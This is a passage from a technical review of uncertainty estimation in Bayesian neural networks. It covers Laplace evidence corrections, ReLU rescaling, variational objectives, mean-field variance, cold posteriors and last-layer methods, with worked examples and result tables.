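| Network | Trained weights, one λ | Trained weights, λ per layer | Linear optimum, one λ | Linear optimum, λ per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small residual network, MNIST | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Transformer, digits as point clouds | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
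| U-Net, image reconstruction | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

The first correction helped in every row, though for the transformer separate precisions had the same effect. The second correction, separate precisions, is harder to assess because it made a large difference to the U-Net but almost none to the normalised ResNet-50, and it also helped the ResNet-50 without normalisation, to which the theory doesn't apply. Perhaps separate precisions help simply because different layers have weights of different sizes.

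Apart from the one-dimensional plots, these results are scores on ordinary test data, and they show that the uncorrected variances were wrong near the training data. An overestimated prior variance would make the model even less confident in a gap in the training data, the opposite of the neural linear model's failure. Antorán and colleagues did not measure this effect.

The first problem seems especially likely to affect Immer and colleagues' loop, because it computes the evidence while the weights are still changing. They tried a correction, but it was slower and did not give good results. In *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited*, Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023) gave the loop a better justification by deriving it as a way to maximise a lower bound on a version of the Laplace evidence that doesn't assume the weights are at a minimum. The loop and the corrected method settle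 at the same points, where the weights minimise the penalised loss and the precisions maximise the evidence. On small regression datasets, full-batch training roughly reached such points, prevented overfitting and did better than early stopping based on validation data. With minibatches or normalisation layers, a network may never reach them.

### Rescaling a ReLU unit

Networks without normalisation layers have a related ambiguity, because rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU unit can leave the function unchanged. Pal and Rai (2026) show in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* that this rescaling still changes the Laplace evidence, the precision that maximises it and the predictive uncertainty.

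They demonstrate the effect on a network with one unit and two positive weights,

f(x) = c ReLU(ax)

with positive inputs. Let κ be the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance, and let q = a² + c². The curvature matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, κq. Leaving out the fit, which rescaling doesn't affect, the log evidence is

½ log(λ/(κq + λ)) − λq/2

Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ² + κqλ − κ = 0, so the selected precision is

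λ = (−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ))/2

If κ = 1 and both weights start at 1, rescaling by 3 gives a = 3 and c = 1/3, and the function is still f(x) = x for positive inputs.

| Weights | q | Selected λ | Log evidence without the fit | Prior variance at x = 1 | Posterior variance at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, c = 1 | 2 | 0.41 | −1.30 | 4.8 | 0.83 |
| a = 3, c = 1/3 | 9.11 | 0.11 | −2.72 | 84 | 0.99 |

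The linear approximation gives the variances in the last two columns, q/λ and q/(κq + λ). The posterior variance rises by only 19%, because the data determine the one direction that matters here, but the prior variance is 17 times larger. In a bigger network, the predictive variance could change by that much at an input that depends on directions the data leave undetermined.

The exact marginal likelihood doesn't have this problem, since it averages over all values of a and c, including both rows of the table. The ambiguity arises because Laplace's method uses only one point. Training to a true minimum of the penalised loss would remove it, since for a fixed product ac the sum of squares is smallest when a = c. Pal and Rai's problem is therefore partly another consequence of incomplete training.

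Their solution is to move every network to a standard scale before computing the evidence. For each hidden unit, let s be the length of the vector of incoming weights, including the intercept, and let t be the length of the vector of outgoing weights. They rescale the unit until

s^(1−g) = t^g

where g is a number between 0 and 1. (They write it as γ, but it has nothing to do with regularisation strength.) With g = 0 every unit has incoming weights of length 1, with g = 1 it has outgoing weights of length 1, and with g = ½ the two lengths are equal. In the small example, g = ½ turns the weights 3 and 1/3 back into 1 and 1, and the selected precision returns to 0.41. In a deeper network, rescaling one unit changes the lengths for its neighbours, so the procedure sweeps through all the units repeatedly. Pal and Rai haven't proved that it always converges, but in their experiments it did so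 within 200 sweeps. Each value of g corresponds to a different prior on the original weights, and they choose g by maximising the evidence.

They tested this on a Fashion-MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They rescaled its units at random, typically by factors of up to about three, to make 20 copies that computed the same function. The selected precision varied by a factor of 4.1 between the copies, the log evidence by 34,700, and the predicted probability of a class by as much as 0.26. After they converted the copies to a standard scale, all 20 gave the same results. In another test, the evidence was higher for a network with 64 units per layer than for one with 128. Rescaling the smaller network strongly enough reversed this ranking in all 400 comparisons without changing either network's function.

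Random rescaling is an artificial test, however, and ordinary training gives much more consistent results. The standard deviation of log λ was 0.016 across 20 separately trained networks, compared with 0.36 across the rescaled copies. But the scale that training produces can still be poor. On a convolutional network trained normally on CIFAR-10, the standard method was far too uncertain, with an average confidence of 53% and an accuracy of 77%. Using the standard scale raised confidence to 64% and lowered negative log-likelihood from 0.877 to 0.734. For three residual networks with normalisation layers, Pal and Rai could apply the method only to the last layer. Those networks were already close to the standard scale, and their predictions hardly changed.

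All these measurements come from ordinary test images. Pal and Rai didn't test unfamiliar inputs or gaps in the data, where the choice of λ matters most.

### The variational lower bound

Variational inference chooses a simple distribution q(w), usually a Gaussian, to stand in for the posterior. It maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

E_q[log p(y | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average log-likelihood under q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior p, which measures how much q differs from p and is zero only when they are identical. The ELBO is below the log marginal likelihood by exactly the divergence between q and the true posterior. Changing the prior can therefore raise the ELBO by increasing the marginal likelihood, or merely by making q a better match for the posterior, which is easiest when the posterior has hardly moved from the prior.

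Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, write out the divergence for large pretrained networks adapted to a new task. In the simplest case the prior has mean μ and variance v for each of the P weights, and q has mean m and a single shared variance s². The best prior variance is then

v = s² + ‖m − μ‖²/P

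and with this value the divergence is (P/2) log(v/s²). If q has half the prior's standard deviation, that is 0.69 per weight. For a network with 23 million weights, the total is about 16 million. Now suppose there are 1,000 training images in ten classes. Guessing at random gives a log-likelihood of −2,303 and perfect predictions give zero, so learning can improve the first term by 2,303 at most. The bound therefore favours leaving q almost equal to the prior and ignoring most of the data, which is severe underfitting.

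The shared variance makes this worse. An exact posterior keeps the prior variance in directions that the data don't determine, and those directions add nothing to the divergence. With a shared variance, one weight can't be made precise without making all 23 million precise.

In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025) multiply the likelihood term by κ = P/N, which is different from Pal and Rai's κ. In the example κ is 23,000, so the maximum gain from learning rises to 53 million, or 2.3 per weight. They compare two versions of a network adapted to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The usual bound was much higher for the version with 28.6% test accuracy, while the reweighted bound was higher for the version with 87.3%.

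They give two justifications. The first is that the new objective is the ordinary ELBO for κ copies of the dataset. This explains why it fits better, but it also means counting the data 23,000 times. In an exact calculation, that would shrink the standard deviation of a well-determined weight by a factor of about 150. The second is that, for class labels, the reweighted objective is still a lower bound on the log evidence, because log probabilities are never positive and multiplying them by κ can only lower the total. This is true, but a very loose bound may not rank priors correctly, and the argument fails for regression, where densities can exceed one.

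The practical gain is speed, because each training run sets the prior variances itself. For a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a grid search over penalties and learning rates took 88 hours, while the new method took 2 hours and 10 minutes. For a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, the grid search took 329 hours and the new method 9.5 hours. The next table compares test accuracies, in per cent, for the ResNet-50 with the prior centred either on the pretrained weights or on zero.

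| Training images | Pretrained centre, grid search | Pretrained centre, reweighted bound | Zero centre, grid search | Zero centre, reweighted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 93.0 |
| Pets, 370 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| Flowers, 510 | 86.1 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 81.2 |

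The reweighted bound is nearly as accurate as the grid search when the prior is centred on the pretrained weights, but worse in every row, by up to 5.7 points, when the prior is centred on zero. The method seems to need a prior mean that is already close to a good solution. Even then, with the vision transformer on the 510 flower images, it reached only 80.5%, compared with 85.8% for the grid search.

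Harvey and colleagues suggest that many users will keep only the fitted means of q, so their image experiments report accuracy but not uncertainty. On two toy datasets, with 5 and 20 points, the reweighted bound came closer than the usual one to the fit of a Gaussian process. Those comparisons concern the fitted functions, so they don't show whether the model is uncertain enough where there are no data.

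*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) chooses the prior before any fine-tuning. It does this for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained network and trains only a small correction to some of its weight matrices. All the training targets share one draw of that correction, so a wide prior implies that the pretrained network's errors on different examples are correlated. The method estimates the prior variance from those correlations. In the earlier two-point example, the estimate is the product of the two targets, which is 1, whereas maximising the marginal likelihood gave 0.5. The method needs no value for the noise variance, because independent noise cancels on average between different examples. The prior can still collapse if the product is negative, as with targets of 1 and −0.2, because the method then sets the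 variance to its minimum value.

On RoBERTa-large, a language model, the method of Kuśmierczyk and colleagues gave better test likelihoods and calibration than selection by marginal likelihood. It was also competitive with the alternatives at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Independent weights and cold posteriors

Most variational methods for networks use a mean-field approximation, in which q treats the weights as independent. This can remove uncertainty in regions with little data, even when the prior is right. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) analyses the approximation for linear regression, where the exact posterior is available for comparison.

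Suppose a linear model has two inputs that are always equal in the training data. The prior variance of each weight and the noise variance are 1, and the squared inputs sum to 98 across both inputs. The data determine the sum of the two weights well but give no information about their difference. The mean-field variance of each weight is the reciprocal of its diagonal entry in the exact posterior's inverse covariance, which gives 1/50. The table shows the epistemic variance for test inputs of length 1.

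| Test input | Prior | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs equal, as in training | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Inputs equal in size but opposite in sign | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

The mean-field variance is twice what it should be where there are data and 50 times too small where there are none. Odgers and colleagues prove that errors in both directions are typical. When all the weights have the same prior variance, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact value. The ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged over the axes of the posterior, is always 1, so too much variance along one axis means too little along another. The overestimate can become extreme when there are many inputs. If 9,800 inputs were always equal instead of two, the mean-field variance for an input like the training data would be 0.99, as if the model had learned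 almost nothing.

This gives one explanation for the cold posterior effect, the finding that Bayesian networks often predict better when their posterior is artificially narrowed. Narrowing the posterior means raising prior times likelihood to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature and values below 1 are cold. In the linear model, this multiplies every variance by T. A temperature of 0.5 would correct the variance in the first row of the table but make the variance in the second row 100 times too small. Correcting the second row would take a temperature of 50. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where cold posteriors did better on data like the training data and warm ones did better on other data.

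Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested how much of the cold posterior effect comes from the prior. They trained networks on three image datasets with four families of prior, from the Gaussian to the heavy-tailed Cauchy, and seven approximate inference methods. Temperatures ranged from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The family of prior made little difference to accuracy or calibration, and the choice of inference method mattered much more. The two mean-field methods improved markedly at low temperatures but were still the weakest at their best temperatures, while Laplace gave mixed results. The best methods, which trained several networks at once and pushed them apart, were less affected by temperature.

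The prior may still matter, because Cheng and colleagues kept each prior's settings fixed, including its scale, which the marginal likelihood normally selects. They also scored every model on standard test sets, with no unfamiliar images or gaps, and tried no temperature above 1. They advise practitioners to choose the inference method first and then tune the temperature on validation data. For a mean-field model, this advice could do harm in regions with little data. A random validation set resembles the training data, so tuning on it will tend to select a low temperature, which narrows the predictions that most need widening.

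## Training methods that keep the prior expressive

Maximising the marginal likelihood doesn't favour features that vary where there are no data. To encourage such features, researchers have added terms to the objective, restricted the feature map, averaged over the network weights and changed the prior on the last layer. Some of these methods need much more computation than ordinary training, and others require the user to know roughly where the model will make predictions.

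### Adding a term for variety

LUNA, short for Learned Uncertainty-Aware, changes the first step of MAP training. Instead of fitting one temporary last layer, Thakur and colleagues fit M of them on the same features and call them auxiliary regressors. Regressor m computes fₘ(x) = φ(x)ᵀw̃ₘ, and training maximises

(1/M) Σₘ log N(y; Φw̃ₘ, σ²I) − γ‖Ψ‖² − λ Σᵢ<ⱼ cos²(∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ)

where Ψ stands for all the weights. The first two terms are the MAP objective, averaged over the regressors. In the third, ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the input. The squared cosine is 1 if two gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular, and λ sets the strength of this diversity penalty. After training, LUNA discards the regressors and computes the exact posterior over w as usual.

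Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data, so that x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ fit equally well. A penalty on squared weights favours x₁ + x₂, whose squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4. If every regressor learns that function, the features need to represent only the sum, and the model predicts zero at (1, −1) with no uncertainty. The diversity penalty favours one regressor learning 2x₁ and another 2x₂, because their gradients are perpendicular. The features must then represent x₁ and x₂ separately, and the two functions give 2 and −2 at (1, −1).

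With a single input variable, each gradient is just one number, and the squared cosine of two non-zero numbers is always 1. The penalty can therefore work on the Cubic Gap data only by comparing lists of slopes over many points. These points come from the training set, so the method relies on the assumption that functions with different slopes near the data also differ in the gap. Thakur and colleagues estimate the slopes by taking random steps away from the training points, and some of these steps may reach into the gap. In their plots, LUNA consistently gave a wide uncertainty band in the gap across random starts and numbers of features.

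Validation likelihood can't identify models with in-between uncertainty, so LUNA takes the top tenth of models by validation log-likelihood, across all settings and random starts, and picks the one with the lowest diversity penalty. Thakur and colleagues searched γ and λ between 0.01 and 100, using 10 random trials followed by 50 iterations of Bayesian optimisation, so the top tenth would be about six models. The cosine in the penalty ignores the length of the gradients, so this choice doesn't determine how wide the uncertainty band should be. Thakur and colleagues suggest that later versions could build in knowledge of the function's length-scale or amplitude.

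All the extra computation is in step one. With 20 regressors there are 190 pairs to compare, and estimating the gradients takes one extra network evaluation per input dimension.

LUNA was usually much more uncertain in the gaps that Thakur and colleagues cut into real datasets, but this made less difference in Bayesian optimisation. On three of four test problems, it ended about as far from the optimum as an ordinary neural linear model. On the fourth, a function of six inputs, the average distance was 0.32 for LUNA, 0.57 for the neural linear model and 0.01 for a Gaussian process. The neural linear model's results varied so much between runs that the difference between it and LUNA may be due to chance.

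Their largest test was predicting age from photographs of actors. They trained on 26,375 men's faces and tested on 10,918 other men and 10,918 women. Compared with the training data, average epistemic uncertainty was 168% higher for the women and 14% higher for the other men. The average error was 11.78 years for the women and 10.22 for the men, so the uncertainty rose far more than the error. The uncertainty is still useful if the aim is to send unfamiliar cases to a person. In a second test, they left everyone aged between 30 and 40 out of training. Uncertainty was 27% higher for the missing ages and 2% higher for new faces of the ages seen in training.

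These results don't show how much the diversity penalty contributed. The images first passed through a pretrained network, and LUNA trained only one hidden layer of 500 units on its outputs. Thakur and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary neural linear model on the same features. They also set γ, λ and α by hand instead of using their selection rule. The logarithm of λ was −2 in the first test and 2 in the second, so the much larger rise in uncertainty came with the much weaker penalty. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the pretrained features and a large prior scale may explain part of the 168%.

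The objective can also specify what the predictions should look like away from the data. Watson, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Linear Models with Functional Gaussian Process Priors*, choose measurement points across the region of interest. At each point they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the neural linear model's predictive distribution and that of a reference model. Training maximises the expected log-likelihood of the data minus the average divergence.

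This helps distinguish between the models with and without a gap feature, which have the same marginal likelihood. Suppose the reference has the same mean as both models and an epistemic standard deviation of 20 in the middle of the Cubic Gap data. Including the noise, the divergence there is about 1.4 for the model with only x³ and a constant, and zero for the model that also has the gap feature.

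Watson and colleagues tried two references: white noise with a fixed variance, and a Gaussian process already fitted to the training data. They also trained a version without the likelihood term, so it only imitates the fitted Gaussian process. The table shows average test log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer of 50 units.

| Dataset | Gaussian process | Marginal likelihood | White-noise reference | Gaussian process reference | Imitation only |
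|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −3.51 | −3.11 | −3.17 | −3.01 | −3.45 |
| Energy | −0.66 | −0.91 | −1.13 | −0.63 | −0.66 |
| Yacht | −0.15 | −1.33 | −1.59 | −0.79 | −0.89 |

The Gaussian process reference gave better scores than the marginal likelihood on all three. The white-noise reference did worse, because it pulls predictions towards zero even where there are data. Imitation reproduced the Gaussian process closely on both energy and concrete, although the Gaussian process was the worst model in the table on concrete.

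These scores come from ordinary test data. Watson and colleagues found in one-dimensional plots that networks trained with the likelihood term could still overfit their features and lose uncertainty away from the data. The averaging may be part of the reason. In the example, the divergence is at most about 1.4, regardless of the number of measurement points, while matching the noise in the 100 targets would improve the fit by about 50 log units.

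The method also needs a bounded region to draw measurement points from, and this region is hard to choose when there are many input variables. The time needed to fit the reference Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training points, and avoiding this was one of the main reasons to use a neural linear model.

### Preserving distances between inputs

In deep kernel learning, an input far from the data can end up with the same features as a training point. One remedy is to restrict the network so that distances between features roughly match distances between inputs. A map g has this property, which mathematicians call bi-Lipschitz, if there are positive numbers c₁ and c₂ such that for all inputs

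c₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ c₂‖x − x′‖

Van Amersfoort and colleagues build their method, DUE, from residual blocks, which compute x + h(x), and limit how much each layer can stretch distances. If h stretches distances by at most a factor c < 1, the whole block multiplies them by at least 1 − c, which prevents collapse, and at most 1 + c, which keeps the map smooth.

This guarantee is weak for a deep network. After ten blocks with c = 0.5, distances could shrink by a factor of 1,000 or grow by a factor of 58. Van Amersfoort and colleagues let each layer stretch distances by up to a factor of 3, the smallest limit that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. This limit doesn't rule out collapse, because a branch that returned −x would need a factor of only 1, and its block would map every input to zero. They acknowledge that the uncertainty comes with no guarantee and that layers that reduce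 image resolution don't preserve distances. The restriction makes collapse less likely in practice, but the evidence for this is experimental.

A distance-preserving feature map needs an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, such as a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. The linear output layer of a neural linear model doesn't meet this requirement. Even with g(x) = x, which preserves distances perfectly, linear regression is most certain between two clusters. With an RBF kernel, a long length-scale still has the same effect as moving all the features closer together. Training usually fits the length-scale on the same objective as the features, so the restriction on the feature map controls only relative distances.

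An earlier method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), applies similar limits but replaces the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features. Its last layer is therefore a neural linear model, and van Amersfoort and colleagues show that this can make its uncertainty outside the data shrink as the training set grows. SNGP gave a wide uncertainty band outside the data with 1,000 training points, but with a million points from the same distribution, the band there was as narrow as near the data.

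This follows from the variance formula. A direction that the training inputs hardly use, with s = 0.01 for 1,000 points and α = σ² = 1, keeps 99% of its prior variance. With a million points, s is about 10 and the direction keeps only 9%, although there are still no data where it matters. DUE, which approximates a full Gaussian process, gave similar uncertainty for both dataset sizes.

DUE requires very little extra computation. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary network. It scored 0.958 for recognising house numbers, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.967 for an ensemble of five networks.

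van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested DUE on a regression task, predicting how much individual infants would benefit from a treatment. The dataset has about 750 cases, and the model could refer the ones it was least certain about to an expert. Referring 10% of cases at random left a typical error of 0.91, while referring the most uncertain 10% left 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks, the corresponding errors were 1.14 and 0.76.

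The results in gaps are less encouraging. Thakur and colleagues adapted SNGP for regression, with an RBF Gaussian process as its output layer, and tested it on real datasets. Its average epistemic uncertainty was lower in the gap than outside it in five of the six tests. They fixed the length-scale at 1 and tuned other settings by hand, so better tuning might improve the results. They did not include DUE in the comparison.

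### Averaging over the network weights, or freezing them

A more direct solution is to stop maximising over θ. Ober and colleagues place a prior on the network weights and sample from the posterior, in which the probability of each θ is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. They then average the predictions of the sampled networks.

Averaging restores the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which feature map is right, and it reduces the influence of maps that copy noise. On the Cubic Gap data, copying the noise greatly raised the marginal likelihood. Maximisation ignores how many settings of θ achieve this, but averaging takes it into account. Roughly, if matching each of the 99 noise values rules out more than 39% of the remaining settings, the rarity of the noise-copying maps cancels their advantage.

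Ober and colleagues first used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on their one-dimensional problem, where the deep kernel had produced a jagged fit. Sampling removed the overfitting and gave greater uncertainty outside the data than an ordinary RBF kernel did. The fit was also good on a smaller version of the dataset.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs gradients over the whole dataset at every step, which is impractical for large image datasets. The experiments on such datasets used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary minibatch updates so that the weights keep moving instead of settling at an optimum. The table compares test log-likelihoods for sampled networks with those from the earlier batch-size experiment. All runs used batches of 100 and no augmented images.

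| Task | Ordinary network, trained | Deep kernel, trained | Ordinary network, sampled | Deep kernel, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | −53.72 | −4.74 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | −2.30 | −1.13 | −1.89 | −1.11 |

Sampling greatly improved results on the face photographs, where the typical error in predicted age also fell by more than half, to 0.16 standard deviations for both models. The sampled ordinary network did almost as well as the sampled deep kernel, so most of the benefit came from averaging over weights and little from the Gaussian process on top. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the deep kernel improved only slightly with sampling and was much better than the ordinary network with or without it.

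Langevin sampling adds little computation to training, but the model must store many networks and run all of them for each prediction. It is also a rougher approximation than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Ober and colleagues evaluated it on ordinary test images, so only the one-dimensional plots show what happens away from the data. The uncertainty in those regions still depends on the prior over θ, which someone has to choose.

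Freezing the network needs far less computation. An ordinary training run fixes θ, and the marginal likelihood then sets only the kernel's few parameters, which it usually does reliably. With the larger batches in the earlier experiment, freezing the network also gave better test likelihoods than continuing to train the network and kernel together.

Freezing the features prevents the marginal likelihood from reshaping them, but it can't add variety that ordinary training left out. If the features come from MAP training on the same data, the prior can be just as narrow as before. Features learned from many other tasks, as in the molecular and retinal studies, are a better starting point.

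### Widening the prior on the last layer

Fiedler and Lucia are the most favourable to the marginal likelihood. They argue that networks with a Bayesian last layer should be trained on it, and that the prior scale can be corrected afterwards. Their argument uses a different way to calculate the epistemic variance. For an input x, write its features, leaving out the constant, as a weighted sum of the training points' features plus a remainder e. The weights νₙ must add up to one but may be negative. If the intercept has a flat prior, then

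φ(x)ᵀVφ(x)/σ² = min [‖ν‖² + (α/σ²)‖e‖²]

where the minimum is over all ways of choosing the weights and the remainder. An input whose features are a mixture of the training features needs no remainder, so its variance stays small for any α. An input whose features have a part that no such mixture can reproduce needs one, and its variance grows with α.

The training points never need a remainder, so they provide little information about how large α should be. In a small example with three training points, Fiedler and Lucia found that the marginal likelihood was almost flat above the α that maximised it. Raising α further barely changed the fit at the training points but greatly improved predictions elsewhere. Their algorithm therefore first trains θ, α and σ² on the marginal likelihood, then changes only α to maximise the log-likelihood of separate validation data.

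They also see an advantage in the objective's tendency to produce few independent features at the training inputs. If those features occupy only part of the feature space, a new input can fall outside that part and be recognized as unfamiliar. With more varied training features, every input might look like a mixture of the training points.

Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the view of Thakur and colleagues, who want the features to support varied functions. A feature that is zero at every training input adds variety in the gap without adding any at the data. With h = 20 and α = 1, the earlier gap feature leaves a remainder of 20 in the middle of the gap, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 20, as before. It is an open question whether training produces such features, and they don't raise the marginal likelihood.

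The formula also tightens the earlier limit for ReLU features that don't bend in the gap. Halfway across, each of these features equals the average of its values at the two edges, so the weights are both ½ and the remainder is zero. The epistemic standard deviation there is at most 0.71 times the noise level, or 2.1 on the Cubic Gap data, however large α is.

Fiedler and Lucia tested their method on one simulated problem with a single input and two outputs. They used smooth tanh units, which makes perfectly straight features unlikely. The noise estimates were 0.051 and 0.17, close to the true values of 0.05 and 0.2. After the correction to α, their model had a higher test log-likelihood than both an ordinarily trained network with the same correction and a variational network with a distribution over every weight. Without the correction, their model did worse than the variational network.

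This result favours the objective, but it comes from a single small simulation in which Fiedler and Lucia stopped training early to avoid overfitting. The second step also needs validation points away from the training data, which a random split doesn't provide. Training uses the whole dataset at every step, and they leave minibatches for future work.

In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) widen the prior by different amounts in different directions. They linearize a trained network in all its weights. The output's derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights are the usual features φ(x), and its derivatives with respect to the earlier weights form a much longer list, ψ(x). Together, these are the features of the neural tangent kernel, which describes how small changes in the weights change the network's outputs.

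Using all the derivatives requires a lot of computation, so they look for a matrix A such that ψ(x) ≈ Aφ(x), and fit it by least squares on the training inputs. Substituting Aφ(x) for ψ(x) leaves a model with only L features, in which the last-layer weights have prior covariance I + AᵀA instead of I. The posterior covariance becomes

V⁻¹ = (I + AᵀA)⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ²

The new prior is at least as wide as the old one in every direction, and the data term is unchanged. The paper's main theorem is that the posterior variance is therefore at least as large as the standard last layer's at every input.

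The theorem doesn't quantify how much larger the variance will be. Every function in the new model is still a weighted sum of the same L features, so if the only feature is x³, the variance at x = 0 remains zero. At x = 1, the data already determine the weight so well that even an infinitely wide prior would raise the standard deviation by less than 0.01%. The limit for features that cross the gap in a straight line still applies, because it holds for any Gaussian prior on the last layer. The approximation also discards the part of ψ(x) that A can't reproduce, which might have varied in the gap.

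Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found consistent improvements over the standard last layer. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, fell on all five regression datasets, for example from 3.39 to 3.10 on the concrete dataset. When they trained on red wines, the score for recognising white wines as unfamiliar rose from 0.88 to 0.96. When they trained on CIFAR-10, the score for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off, scored slightly higher at 0.92.

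The largest difference was in the wheel bandit, a simulated decision problem in which one action is always fairly good and the others give high rewards only in small regions. An overconfident model keeps choosing the safe action and never finds those regions. In the hardest version, the standard last layer's regret (the reward lost compared with the best choices) was 55.8% of the regret from choosing at random, while the new layer's was 21.8%.

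After the network is trained, inference takes about as long as with a standard last layer, apart from calculating the derivatives needed for A. Using only 40% of the training points in the regression tests hardly changed the results. Part of the improvement may come from a larger prior, which raising α would also provide. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use only a one-dimensional illustration to test the method in gaps between clusters, where its dependence on the original features matters most.

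### Learning the last layer's distribution with a variational bound

Computing the exact marginal likelihood requires the whole dataset at each update. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, replace it with a bound that is a sum over data points and therefore works with minibatches. They learn a Gaussian q over the last-layer weights, with mean w̄ and covariance S, and maximise

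Σₙ [log N(yₙ; w̄ᵀφₙ, σ²) − φₙᵀSφₙ/(2σ²)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where φₙ holds the features of training point n and p is the prior. The computation grows with the square of the number of features instead of the cube. In regression, the bound equals the log marginal likelihood when q is the exact posterior. At a full optimum, this method therefore favours the same features as the exact objective and could overfit in the same way.

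Harrison and colleagues expected this problem but didn't see it, which they attribute to the randomness of minibatches. They also keep the prior scale fixed, penalise the network weights and put a prior on the noise variance. Each of these limits one way the marginal likelihood can collapse.

Harrison and colleagues compared a variational last layer with exact marginal likelihood training and got mixed results. The variational version had better test likelihood on three of six regression datasets, worse on two, and the same on wine. On the energy dataset, its negative log-likelihood was 1.37, compared with 0.69 for exact training. In the hardest wheel bandit, its regret was 24.4%, close to the tangent-kernel method's 21.8%. They also fit a cubic function with a gap in the data, and the uncertainty rises in the gap, as it should. But that model also has a distribution over the weights of the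 earlier layers, so the plot doesn't show that a variational last layer is enough by itself.

Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, instead make the prior more flexible. They build on the finding that a fully flexible prior chosen by maximizing the marginal likelihood equals its own posterior, and that a deep ensemble is one such prior. They aim to learn a prior that is slightly less extreme than an ensemble and needs only one training run.

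One method first trains a classifier in the ordinary way, then discards its last layer and freezes the rest. A normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into a more complicated distribution, generates new last-layer weights. Training the flow maximises the log-likelihood of the training labels, averaged over the generated weights. The divergence term disappears because the prior and the posterior are the same distribution.

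This objective has no term that favors variety, and concentrating the distribution on the best weights never makes the objective worse. Villecroze and colleagues rely on the flow's invertibility to keep the distribution from collapsing completely to one setting of the weights. Invertibility rules out an exact point mass, but the distribution can still become very narrow.

In their tests, the method performed about as well as others that need similar computation. When the model had trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.94 at recognising house numbers, the same as a last-layer Laplace approximation and better than the 0.91 of an ensemble of five ordinary networks. With the two datasets swapped, it scored 0.86, against 0.92 for Laplace and 0.97 for the ensemble. When it had trained on clothing images, it scored 0.72 at recognising handwritten digits, against 0.82 for Laplace and 0.84 for the ensemble.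 Villecroze and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't match ensembles overall, and suggest that this is because of the simplifications they made to keep it tractable. One of these was to learn a distribution over only the last layer, so every sampled classifier uses the same features, whereas each network in an ensemble learns its own.
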